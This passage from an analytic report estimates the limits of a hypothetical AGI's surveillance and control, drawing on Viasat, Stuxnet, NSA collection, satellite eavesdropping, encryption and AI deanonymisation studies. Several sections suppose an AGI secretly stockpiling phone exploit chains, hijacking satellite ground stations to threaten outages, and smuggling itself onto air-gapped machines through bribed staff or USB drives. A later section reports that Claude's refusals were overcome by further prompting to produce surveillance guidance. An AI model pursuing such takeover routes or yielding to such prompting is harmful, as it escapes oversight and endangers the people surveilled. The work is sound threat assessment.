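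Central updates therefore protect supported phones well against known exploits, but poorly against a new exploit that spreads within hours. ETV Bharat's *Hackers Use Spyware Ads To Turn 6,600 Genuine Websites Into 'Infection Delivery* (2026) reports that Scott Helme, who investigated the expired web addresses, sees signs that the criminals are preparing to use flaws that have no patch. A very capable AI system might secretly prepare exploit chains for all current phones and use them all at once, which could give it access to a large share of the world's phones for a few days. Keeping that access would be harder, because the outbreak would expose its exploits, restarts would remove much of the spyware, and it would need new chains after each round of patches. A more intelligent system could produce new chains faster, unless defences such as memory tagging make usable flaws too rare.

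### Data without a break-in

Some companies already have much of this data with the owner's permission. A navigation app needs the phone's location, and a messaging app may ask for the contacts, photos and microphone. An intruder who controlled a popular app's servers could collect that data too, but only what the app's permissions allow. A weather app with access to the location cannot read messages, and current phones show an indicator when an app uses the microphone.

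Apple's and Google's operating systems run nearly all smartphones, so a malicious update could reach far more people than any exploit kit has. But a phone installs a system update only if it carries a digital signature made with the manufacturer's secret key, so breaking into the server that distributes updates is not enough. Manufacturers guard these keys closely. An AI system would have to steal the key, get malicious code past the engineers who approve updates, or persuade or force the company to sign it. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple create and sign special software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone.

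## Satellites, radio links and machines kept offline: Viasat and Stuxnet

The phones, servers and TV boxes in the cases so far all had an ordinary internet connection. Satellites can only be contacted by radio, and some machines have no outside connection at all. An attack on a satellite network in 2022 and an earlier one on an Iranian nuclear plant show how attackers have dealt with these obstacles.

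A satellite system has three main parts: the spacecraft, which carries the radio equipment; the ground stations, which control it and connect it to the internet; and the customer's terminal, usually a dish and a modem. Internet traffic reaches the operator's ground network as it does any company's, and it reaches the terminal through the satellite. Most communications satellites in high orbits only amplify and repeat the signals they receive, so a customer's data pass through without affecting the satellite's controls. The control station sends steering commands to the spacecraft over a separate radio link.

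### How attackers disabled Viasat's modems

In 2022, the American company Viasat owned KA-SAT, a satellite that provides broadband in Europe. On 24 February, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of KA-SAT customers' modems went offline. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device meant to let only authorised people into a company's network from outside. They then moved to the part of the network that manages the modems. Aerospace America notes that two outside investigations, one of which examined an attacked modem, reached the same conclusion as Viasat about how the attackers got in.

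Just after 3:00 UTC, modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. The attackers also sent management commands to a large number of modems at once, overwriting key data in their memory. Between about 4:15 and 5:00, modems across much of Europe dropped off the network. Viasat doesn't give an exact number of affected modems, but the attack hit most of those active in Ukraine. The modems had no physical damage and a factory reset could restore them, but many customers needed new ones, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March.

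The attack also cut off remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, though the turbines kept running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Why Space Infrastructure's Biggest Cyber Risk Never Leaves the Ground*. The magazine adds that Ukraine's military used some of the modems to communicate. Viasat writes that the attack did not affect the government customers it managed directly, so Ukrainian forces may have been using the ordinary consumer service. US officials blamed Russia's military, according to press reports listed in Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*.

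Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had compromised the satellite, customers' data or customers' computers. Viasat had reason to play down its own failure, but other customers of the same satellite stayed online, which would be hard to explain if the attackers had disabled it. The damage was confined to one section of the network, which a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat ran for Viasat.

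The attackers had access to tens of thousands of modems but gave it up by erasing the modems' memory. If they had kept the modems working, they might have recorded which services each household contacted and when, though encryption would have hidden most of the content.

### Reaching the spacecraft itself

The Viasat attack is weak evidence that satellites are safe, because the attackers may not have needed to break into the satellite itself. Infosecurity Magazine points out that an intruder who controls the ground stations can reach the spacecraft through them. A US congressional commission reported that in 2008 intruders completed every step needed to command Terra, a NASA Earth-observation satellite, but sent no commands. TechRadar's *NASA's ground control software has a worrying security flaw* describes a vulnerability from August 2026 that could have let outsiders contact spacecraft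 through a browser-based control program.

Poirier (2026), in *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, counted 407 cyber operations against the space industry by searching Telegram channels, criminal forums and other public sources. But the industry includes much more than spacecraft. In 2024, for example, hackers linked to Ukraine deleted about 2 petabytes of data from a Russian satellite data centre, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI 장착한 해커들, ‘위성’도 뚫는다* (2026).

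The same newspaper describes a way to misuse a satellite without taking control of it. On 18 January 2026, Iranian state television showed ten minutes of video supporting the opposition. Experts suspect that attackers sent a powerful signal on the satellite's frequency, so that it relayed their programme instead of the official one. This would not have required a password. Iran called the incident a technical fault.

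User terminals can be hard to attack one at a time. Mediasat's *Исследователи заявили о полном взломе терминала Starlink Standard Actuated* (2026) reports that a security team called Darknavy gained full control of a current terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in 2026. Software methods alone were not enough, so the team had to buy the terminal, take it apart and attack its electronics. An AGI could not do this to millions of terminals on people's roofs, although studying one might reveal a software flaw that they all share. The Viasat attackers didn't have to touch any modems, because the operator's management network could send commands to all of them.

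Satellites are hard to defend once they are in orbit. Nobody can inspect or replace their hardware, which may be in use for a decade or more, and a ground station can contact a satellite in low orbit only while it passes overhead. If AI finds flaws faster, operators can patch some of them by radio, but hardware flaws will remain until the satellite is retired.

### Listening without taking control

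A satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,786 km above the equator, stays over the same point on Earth and can broadcast to as much as 40% of the planet's surface. Anyone in that area with a suitable dish can receive its signals. In *Don't Look Up*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested what an eavesdropper could learn this way. They put a television dish on a university roof in San Diego, with a motor to turn it and a card to record the signal. The parts cost $650 in total.

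The researchers received signals from 39 satellites, about 14% of those worldwide that use the same frequency band. These satellites carried 411 transponders, the units that receive a signal and send it back down. Half of the links contained unencrypted internet traffic. They found phone calls and text messages bound for remote mobile masts, ship-tracking data from military systems, inventory lists from shops, bank network traffic and repair tickets for power grids.

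*Eavesdropping on Internal Networks via Unencrypted Satellites*, by Zhang and colleagues, explains that the researchers did not transmit anything. They could not send a text message, alter a stock list or steer a satellite. They also heard only one side of each exchange, because terminals aim their signals narrowly at the satellite. But a passive listener leaves no trace, so the network's owner can't discover the eavesdropping and stop it. Hugging Face, by contrast, was able to discover and stop the agents on its servers.

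A single dish took about a day to scan all 411 transponders and recorded three minutes from each, or 0.2% of the day. Listening to all of them continuously would take about 411 cards at $230 each and a fixed dish for each of the 25 satellite positions, for a total of roughly $100,000 before computers and storage. A government or a rich company could easily afford this, but people would still have to install the dishes, and covering the world's satellites in this band would take at least seven such sites.

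Encryption would remove most of the problem, and satellite television has used it for decades to stop people watching without paying. Zhang and colleagues suggest that other users do without it because it takes up bandwidth and power, sellers may charge extra for it, and it makes faults harder to find. Some customers probably don't know that their link is open. After the researchers warned them, T-Mobile, Walmart and the Alaskan phone company KPU fixed their links, and new scans confirmed the fixes. Nearly all web browsing was already encrypted, because browsers and websites encrypt it themselves.

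The study did not cover satellites in low orbits, such as Starlink's. Zhang and colleagues understand that those links are encrypted but did not check. *Cybersecurity analysis of the Iridium satellite network* (Laskov, 2026) summarizes research on another low-orbit network, Iridium, which has 66 satellites and about 2.5 million subscribers. The researchers found that its voice, messaging and data services had no encryption and that its traffic revealed users' locations.

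### What an AGI could gain from satellites

An AGI might attack satellites to cause disruption. Mobile networks, power grids and stock exchanges use the Global Positioning System (GPS) as a clock, and aircraft and ships use it to navigate. The research institute RTI International estimated in 2019 that a GPS outage would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. Some remote islands, ships and rural areas also have few ways to communicate except by satellite. An AGI that broke into the ground stations of several operators could disrupt timing, navigation and communications at once, and could threaten to do it again.

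An AGI would have more trouble keeping control of satellites. Less than 5% of the world's communications travel by satellite, and many important users have backup clocks and cables. Operators can disconnect a compromised ground station, and governments can track satellites and in some cases destroy them. An AGI with no rockets or factories could not replace the satellites it lost.

Satellites would also reveal less about individuals than people often assume. A phone calculates its position from GPS signals and sends nothing back, so an attacker who controlled the GPS satellites could give phones a false position but couldn't use the satellites to track them. The best commercial satellite images show details about 30 cm across, so a person seen from above fills only one or two pixels. Even with 500 imaging satellites, each photographing a strip 20 km wide, an AGI would see a given place on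 the equator only about every six hours, and clouds would often block the view. It could see that a car had left a house, but it would need other data to know who was driving.

### How far a hijacked radio can reach

Radio waves spread out as they travel, so a receiver twice as far away gets a quarter of the power. Engineers call this reduction free-space path loss:

L = (4π × d × f ÷ c)²

Here d is the distance, f the frequency and c the speed of light. L is how many times weaker the signal is when it arrives, assuming nothing is in the way and both antennas work equally well in every direction. *Fluid Antenna-Aided Robust Secure Uplink Transmission in LEO Satellite Constellations* (Wang, Li and Tang, 2026) gives the lower signal loss over shorter distances as one reason that low orbits suit communications, and counts 11,154 Starlink satellites in orbit as of October 2026.

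The table applies the formula to a 0.1-watt Wi-Fi transmitter operating at 2.4 gigahertz. A receiver produces random electrical noise of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts on a common 20-megahertz Wi-Fi channel.

| Distance | Path loss | In decibels | Signal compared with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 80 | 12,000 times stronger |
| 550 km (a low satellite) | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 155 | 2,500 times weaker |
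| 35,786 km (a geostationary satellite) | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 191 | 10 million times weaker |

A receiver can still extract data from a signal weaker than the noise, but only slowly. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that the highest possible data rate is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the width of the channel and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. For the low satellite this gives about 12 kilobits per second, too little even for the 16 kilobits of compressed speech. For the geostationary satellite it gives about 3 bits per second. Greater intelligence can't beat these rates with the same power, channel and antennas.

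The 1.1-metre dish in San Diego makes a signal from the direction it faces roughly 10,000 times stronger than a simple antenna would, which is what makes satellite broadband possible. Software cannot give a hijacked TV box a dish or make its radio transmit on frequencies it was not built for. The box can attack a neighbour's Wi-Fi, but to reach anything farther away it has to go through the home's internet connection or another hijacked device nearby.

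Some phones now connect directly to satellites in low orbits, mainly for messages and emergency calls where there is no mobile mast. The satellites make up for the phone's weak signal with large, sensitive antennas. Phones in deserts and at sea can therefore reach a network, but their data still pass through the operator's systems. The link is slow and needs a clear view of the sky, so an intruder could probably use it to collect text and locations, but not days of recorded sound.

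### Stuxnet and the air gap at Natanz

Stuxnet was a worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, where the control systems were not connected to the internet. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially confirmed this.

The worm could spread on USB drives, and somebody probably carried it into the plant on one. The security company Symantec traced the recorded infections back to five organisations in Iran, which suggests that the attackers infected suppliers whose staff or equipment then entered the plant. In 2019 journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped get an early version inside. In either case, a person had to bring the worm in, knowingly or not.

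Stuxnet used four zero-days to spread and take over Windows computers, but its makers also had to know the plant in detail. One part of the code acted only if it found a particular type of Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors. The converters had to come from one of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, and run between 807 and 1,210 hertz. The worm then briefly raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz, close to the speed at which the centrifuges would break, and weeks later cut it to 2 hertz. It hid the altered code from the plant's engineers.

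The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the plant. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The worm had also infected about 100,000 computers by September 2010, most of them in Iran, but it did almost no damage to them because they did not control the kind of equipment it was designed to attack.

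A more intelligent attacker could remove some of these difficulties. It could find the zero-days and write the code much faster than a team of people. It might also need less knowledge in advance, because a whole AI model now fits on a USB drive (the smaller Qwen model in Palisade's experiment takes up 27 gigabytes). A copy could study an unfamiliar plant from inside if it found a computer there powerful enough to run it.

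An AGI would still need someone or something to carry its software to an offline machine. It could trick or pay an employee, or infect a supplier's laptop and wait, but it could not choose when the laptop was brought inside. To spy on the people in a building, it would also need a steady flow of data to the outside, whereas Stuxnet could do its damage without further orders. If the data leaves on a USB drive once a week, it can be a week old by the time the AGI receives it. In laboratories, researchers have leaked data from air-gapped machines through sound, light, heat and stray radio waves, but these methods are slow and need the attacker's software to be on the machine already.

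### People who are not online

Many people have no device to break into. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet. The other 2 billion are offline. The share online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones.

Most offline people live within range of a mobile network. About 97% of the population is covered by at least 3G, and at least 21% could get a signal but do not use the internet. Cost is one reason. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, about three times what ITU considers affordable.

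People who don't use the internet can still leave digital traces. Among people aged 10 and over, 84% own a mobile phone, which is more than the share of the population that uses the internet, so some offline people must own one. Even a basic phone gives the network operator a record of calls and approximate locations. The share of people online also rose by about two percentage points in the past year. But an AGI that took over every connected device today would have no browsing history, app data or private online messages for roughly one person in four.

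## Reading everything that is collected: mass surveillance by the NSA

An AGI that obtained the communications of 6.3 billion internet users would still have to read them. Intelligence agencies faced this problem long before language models existed. The best-documented case is the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish secret documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The documents revealed the largest publicly known attempt to collect communications.

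### What the NSA collected, and where

The NSA collected data at a few points that many people's communications pass through, so it did not have to break into millions of phones. Phone companies delivered records of calls. Internet companies such as Google and Microsoft handed over messages from the accounts of chosen foreigners. *More on NSA Data Collection* (Schneier, 2013) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that telecoms companies, under orders from a secret court, searched the traffic on their cables using the NSA's criteria. The agency also intercepted foreign communications abroad, where it mostly did not need court orders.

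The Journal reported that the system could reach about 75% of US internet traffic. In a *Joint Statement*, the NSA and ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence, denied that the NSA sifts through that much and said it "touches" 1.6% of world traffic. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that the two figures measure different things, since the first is what the system can reach inside the United States and the second is a share of world traffic.

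*The National Security Agency* (2013), a public memo by the NSA, reports that the internet carried 1,826 petabytes a day. The agency touched about 29 petabytes of that, or 1.6%, and selected 0.025% of what it touched, or 7.3 terabytes, for review. The memo concludes that analysts look at 0.00004% of the world's traffic, but its figures work out to 0.0004%, ten times as much.

Even the corrected percentage is misleading, because most internet traffic is video and very little is text. If each of today's 6.3 billion users writes 1,000 words a day, at six bytes a word, together they produce 38 terabytes of text. The NSA touched 29 petabytes each day, more than 700 times as much. So 1.6% of the traffic could in principle include every written message in the world, though there is no evidence that it did.

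The NSA's human analysts could not have read all this. As plain text, 7.3 terabytes would be 1.2 trillion words. Reading that at 250 words per minute would take 10 million people an eight-hour day. Either most of the selected data was not text, or software did most of the reviewing.

### What the telephone records were worth

The programme that outsiders examined most closely collected telephone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent US government agency, studied it with access to classified briefings. The board's chairman presented the findings to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014).

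The NSA collected nearly all the call records of certain American phone companies. Each record listed the two phone numbers and the call's date, time and length, but not the conversation. Such data about a communication are called metadata. Analysts could start a search only from a number that one of 22 officials had approved because of a suspected link to terrorism. The search returned that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number has 100 contacts and none overlap, these three steps reach about a million numbers.

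The programme was meant to prevent a failure like the one before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NSA had intercepted calls between one of the hijackers and a safe house in Yemen without realising he was in San Diego. The agency wrote in its 2013 memo that the telephone records "played a role" in 12 of 13 terrorism cases linked to the United States.

The board judged that the programme had minimal value. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack. The two accounts are compatible, because records can play a role by confirming what investigators already know. Medine testified that the programme largely duplicated the FBI's own work.

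Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let the NSA request records from the phone companies instead. According to PCLOB, the new programme led to 15 intelligence reports and gave the FBI information it did not already have in only two instances. The board attributes this partly to changes in technology.

These results are weak evidence about an AGI that reads everyone's messages, since the NSA had only call records here and searched outwards from people it already suspected. But they show that data on nearly everybody can add little to ordinary detective work. The memo's main success story came from reading the communications of chosen targets. While monitoring al-Qaeda members in Pakistan, the agency noticed a contact in the United States, who turned out to be planning to bomb the New York subway.

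### What encryption changed

In 2013, anyone with access to a cable could read much of what passed through it. Even in late 2015, only about 40% of the web pages that Firefox users loaded came over an encrypted connection. After Snowden's disclosures, internet companies encrypted the links between their data centres, and in 2016 WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption for its billion users. Today a cable tap reveals mostly metadata, such as which server a phone contacted and when.

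Suppose an AGI tries to guess a 128-bit key and can test 10¹⁸ keys per second, a million times as many as in the earlier example:

2¹²⁸ ÷ 10¹⁸ per second ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds ≈ 10¹³ years

On average it would find the key in half that time, which is still almost 400 times the age of the universe. A million such machines would need about five million years. Intelligence doesn't help with guessing, because with a good cipher there is no way to tell whether one wrong key is closer to the right one than another.

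Attackers therefore get around the encryption. They can read messages on a hacked phone, or copy chats that people have backed up to a company's servers without end-to-end encryption. Software errors can also make keys easy to guess. Between 2006 and 2008, a mistake in the Debian operating system left programs with only 32,768 possible keys of each type and length, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all.

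An AGI could also take over a surveillance system that a government has already built. In 2024, US officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several American phone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

A far better mathematician might also find a fast way to break the ciphers themselves. No one has proved that this is impossible, and such a proof would settle a major open problem in mathematics, which is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

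Quantum computers mainly threaten the methods that two devices use to agree on a key. The US standards agency NIST published the first standards for replacements in 2024, and messaging apps such as Signal and Apple's iMessage have begun to switch. A quantum computer could in theory find the 128-bit key itself in about 2⁶⁴ steps, but doubling the key length restores the protection. Neither change protects messages that somebody has already recorded and can decrypt once a large enough quantum computer exists.

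### The cost of reading everybody's messages

Suppose an AGI obtains the text anyway, and each person produces 1,000 words a day. At three-quarters of a word per token, 6.3 billion people produce 8.4 trillion tokens a day. For each person, a model reads the day's messages and writes a 50-token note. The table assumes that a small commercial model costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, and that a leading model costs $5 and $25 respectively. These are round figures in line with recent list prices. The table also assumes that human readers read 250 words per minute, work eight hours every day and earn $20,000 a year.

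| Reader | Cost per year | Cost per person read |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5 million people | $1.05 trillion | $167 |
| Leading AI model | $18 billion | $2.90 |
| Small AI model | $350 million | 6 cents |

The small model would cost about 3% of the NSA's 2013 budget, which was $10.8 billion according to a leaked document. The NSA could also afford the hardware. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations to read a token, so an H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed reads 25,000 tokens per second. Reading everything would take about 4,000 of these chips, which would fit in one data centre.

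The number of words is a guess, and many languages need more tokens than English, but ten times as much text would still cost the small model's owner only about $3.5 billion a year. Each person also says roughly 16,000 words a day, and the small model could read everyone's speech for about another $5 billion a year once other software had transcribed it.

Understanding the messages costs more than reading each one once, because a message like "Usual place at six?" can't be understood without earlier ones. If the small model reread each person's messages from the past year every day, the cost would rise to over $100 billion a year. Keeping a running summary of 1,000 words per person would be much cheaper, but it would leave out details that might matter later.

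AI therefore largely removes one old limit on mass surveillance, the shortage of people to read what is collected. It does not provide access to the text, and a cheap model will misread many jokes, quotations and private references.

### Security services that already use AI

Governments have started to use AI in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company found among users of its Claude models between January and July. Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service, so these cases are not a representative sample.

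The largest was in Mali. A single consultant, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, and flags those who use encryption. It can also produce a dossier on any phone number without a court order. A model other than Claude writes the dossiers on the service's own computers, so the platform kept running after Anthropic banned the consultant's account. The data came from the mobile networks, so the intelligence service did not need an exploit for each phone.

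In other cases, AI did the work of analysts. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a single Chinese religious affairs office that replaced many teams of analysts and produced thousands of investigations a month. An Iranian organisation used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition accounts. It claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, or about one in 14,000. Except in Mali, the operations mostly watched groups these governments already considered hostile, so they are evidence more of cheaper targeted surveillance than of machines reading everyone's messages.

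Claude's refusals did not reliably prevent misuse. It declined to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a user linked to the Chinese police, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to "control". It also refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling but complied with many of their requests for surveillance software.

### Searching for one person in a million

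One company had Claude sort social media users by political leaning and rate its confidence in each judgement. The usefulness of such labels depends on their accuracy and on how common the trait is in the population. In the earlier example, one person in a hundred was a secret opponent, and half the people on the list were not opponents. People planning a terrorist attack are far rarer, so a list of them made with the same accuracy would contain a larger share of innocent people.

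If one person in a million is planning an attack, a country of 300 million people has 300 attackers. A detector that correctly classifies 99% of attackers and 99% of everyone else would find 297 of the attackers, but it would also flag about 3 million innocent people. Only about one in 10,000 flagged people would be an attacker.

More tests can help if their errors are independent. A second 99% accurate test would leave 294 attackers and 30,000 innocent people flagged, a third would leave 291 and 300, and a fourth would leave 288 and 3. But a novelist researching a bomb plot will look suspicious in her searches, messages and purchases, so tests based on these records will tend to make the same mistake. An AGI might recognise that she is a novelist from other messages about her book, if there are any.

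### Putting names to anonymous accounts

A system can also reduce false alarms by answering only when it is confident. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues used this approach in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) to identify people who write under pseudonyms. Encryption doesn't protect these people, because their posts are public.

The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the data of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. An AI agent with web search then identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and mostly gave no answer in the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. In a larger test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the same people among 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set so that 99% of its answers were right, their method found 45% of the people,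 compared with 0.1% for an older method. People who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to identify than people who try to hide.

Lermen and colleagues also estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a version of their method would find 9% of the matches, and 90% of its answers would be right. Among 10 million accounts, that means 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, which requires a false alarm rate of about one in a million. But the researchers tested the method on only 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if it made no mistakes on those, its true false alarm rate could be as high as one in 1,700, which would produce about 6,000 false alarms alongside the 90 correct answers. A detector for terrorists has the same problem, because it would take millions of test cases to show that its error rate is low enough.

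*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) revisits a well-known privacy failure, Netflix's release of film ratings without names. With the fewest clues per person, AI agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for a classical method. In other tests, the agents sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked to.

Results for ordinary people may be much lower. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on real people with public web pages, and the five best model set-ups identified the person in 47% to 48% of them. Among 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, the researchers could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher, because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the right answers.

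Removing names from the text did little to protect people the models could already identify. In a sample of interviews with such people, at least one model still identified 85.3% of the people after Wen and Li masked names and similar details. Telling the models to protect privacy cut correct identifications from 75.1% to 21.6%. However, in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had found it during its search, so anyone with access to the search records could read it.

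## Traits and movements: Facebook likes and phone locations

Someone who has collected a person's digital traces still has to infer what they don't record. Researchers have tested how well this works using the pages people like on Facebook and the mobile masts their phones connect to. These data reveal a good deal about what a person is usually like and where they usually go, but much less about the days when they do something unusual.

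### What Facebook likes reveal

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their likes and profiles through a Facebook app. Many had also taken psychological tests. The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 liked items, and entered a 1 wherever someone had liked an item. They condensed each row into at most 100 numbers that describe how closely a person's likes follow common patterns, then used a simple statistical model to predict each trait from these numbers. They fitted the model on nine-tenths of the people, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until everyone had been in the test group once.

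The table converts their scores into correct predictions out of 100 cases. For yes-or-no traits, each case is a pair of people, one from each group, and the model predicts which is which. For the other traits, each case is one person, and the model predicts whether that person is above or below average (the conversion assumes bell-shaped distributions). Guessing would get 50 right in every row.

| Trait | Score | Right out of 100 |
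|---|---|---|
| African American or white | AUC 0.95 | 95 pairs |
| Male or female | AUC 0.93 | 93 pairs |
| Gay or straight (men) | AUC 0.88 | 88 pairs |
| Democrat or Republican | AUC 0.85 | 85 pairs |
| Gay or straight (women) | AUC 0.75 | 75 pairs |
| Parents stayed together until the person was 21 | AUC 0.60 | 60 pairs |
| Age | correlation 0.75 | 77 people |
| Openness to new experiences | correlation 0.43 | 64 people |
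| Extraversion | correlation 0.40 | 63 people |
| Satisfaction with life | correlation 0.17 | 55 people |

The model rarely relied on obvious clues. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so most of the evidence came from popular pages such as Britney Spears. Avoiding the pages that name a trait is therefore not enough to hide it. Some clues had no visible connection with the trait, such as liking "Curly Fries", which was among the best predictors of high intelligence. A clue like that could stop working when tastes change.

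Picking the gay man from a pair is easier than judging one man alone, because one man in each pair is certain to be gay. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay, so false alarms are a problem here too. If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the gay men would flag about 22 gay men and 46 straight men in every thousand men. The labels also came from people's own profiles. Men who conceal that they are gay may like different pages from men who are open about it, and the same may be true of people who conceal their politics, so the study is weak evidence about the secret opponents on Amodei's list.

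Personality was much harder to predict than sex or ethnicity. Guessing the average age for everyone in the sample would typically be off by 10 years, and the model reduced this error to about 6.6 years. For the personality trait of openness, it reduced the typical error from guessing the average by only about 10%.

Part of the difficulty comes from the questionnaire. When people answered the openness questions twice, their scores correlated at 0.50, so likes predicted someone's answers almost as well as that person's earlier answers did. If the differences between the two rounds were pure chance, even a system that knew everyone's true openness would correlate at only √0.50 ≈ 0.71 with one round of answers. Greater intelligence would not help an AGI exceed that limit, because it would have to predict random errors.

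Changeable traits were also harder to predict. The model did only moderately well on whether someone was single, which Kosinski and colleagues suggest is because relationships begin and end. They also suggest that it did poorly on satisfaction with life because a person's mood on the day affects the answers, while likes build up over years. Income, which usually changes slowly, was about as predictable as openness. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) used the likes and status updates of 2,623 Americans to predict their income, with a correlation of 0.43.

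### What "better than a spouse" measured

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a model of this kind with people who knew the volunteers. The 86,220 volunteers answered 100 questions about their own personality, and friends and relatives of some of them filled in a 10-question form about the volunteer they knew. The study measured accuracy by agreement with the volunteers' own answers. The model's judgements correlated with those answers at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.49 for the friends and relatives.

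The computer did better with more likes. The University of Cambridge's account, *Facebook's Infection*, reports that the computer needed 10 likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 likes.

The contest was to reproduce someone's answers to a questionnaire. The computer had an advantage because the researchers had trained it on the answers of many thousands of other volunteers, while a spouse got ten questions and no practice. If a man considers himself patient and his wife disagrees, her answer counts as wrong, although she may be right.

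Youyou and colleagues also checked the judgements against other facts, such as drug use and political attitudes, and the computer again did better than the human judges. But these are also fairly lasting characteristics. Nobody asked the spouses to predict what their partners would say or do the next day. Spouses would have a great advantage at this, because they know about things like a dentist's appointment or a quarrel with a brother, which Facebook likes don't reveal.

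### Language models that read people's writing

Most studies find weaker correlations than 0.56. Azucar and colleagues pooled the results of many social media studies and found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, according to *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*. At these levels, digital traces account for about 8% to 16% of the differences between people in these traits.

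Language models can judge personality from what people write without special training, and so far they have done about as well as older methods. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites one study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read Facebook posts and reached correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 with people's own answers. In another, ChatGPT reached roughly 0.25 to 0.40, but its stated confidence didn't reliably show whether it was right. It therefore couldn't reduce its errors by answering only when confident, as the system that identified Hacker News users did.

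Personality may be harder to infer from conversation than from written posts. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested three models on 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The highest correlation was 0.27. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), which tested GPT-4 and four smaller models, calls inferring personality from text an unresolved problem.

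These results do not show how much an AGI could infer. The models were weaker than the best available in late 2026, and they were given only a small sample of each person's words. The 555 interviewees had described themselves in a questionnaire with only two questions per trait, which limits how well any model could score. A system that read ten years of someone's private messages would probably do better, but nobody has published such a test.

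### Cambridge Analytica

The British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed it could work out American voters' personalities and choose the messages most likely to sway them. An app by the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan had collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, by Facebook's estimate. Most of them had never installed the app, because at the time an app could also collect data about its users' friends. Cambridge Analytica worked for Ted Cruz and then for Donald Trump during the 2016 presidential campaign, and closed in 2018 after the data collection became a scandal.

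The company obtained the data, but there is no good evidence that the profiles changed the election. Kogan told British members of parliament that the scores were of little use for targeting advertisements, and Trump's campaign staff denied using them. Kogan and the campaign both had reasons to play down their part, but wider research also gives little support to the company's claims. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigning. Their best estimate was that contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections.

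The best evidence for personality targeting comes from selling products. In 2017, some of the researchers who worked on Facebook likes reported that advertisements matched to people's personalities led to up to 50% more purchases than others. Critics replied that Facebook's own software had influenced who saw which advertisement, so the groups may not have been comparable. Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that an AGI could make correct predictions about each person, because an advertiser can profit from a few more sales per thousand people using scores that are wrong about a large share of them.

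### The phone study behind the 93% figure

Predictions of where people will be are easier to check than predictions of their traits. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) wanted to know how well any method could predict, hour by hour, which phone mast a person would be near. They used three months of a mobile company's billing records, which listed the nearest mast each time a customer used the phone. Each mast covered about 3 square kilometres on average. The researchers selected 50,000 frequent callers from about 10 million customers and later dropped 5,000 whose records had too many gaps.

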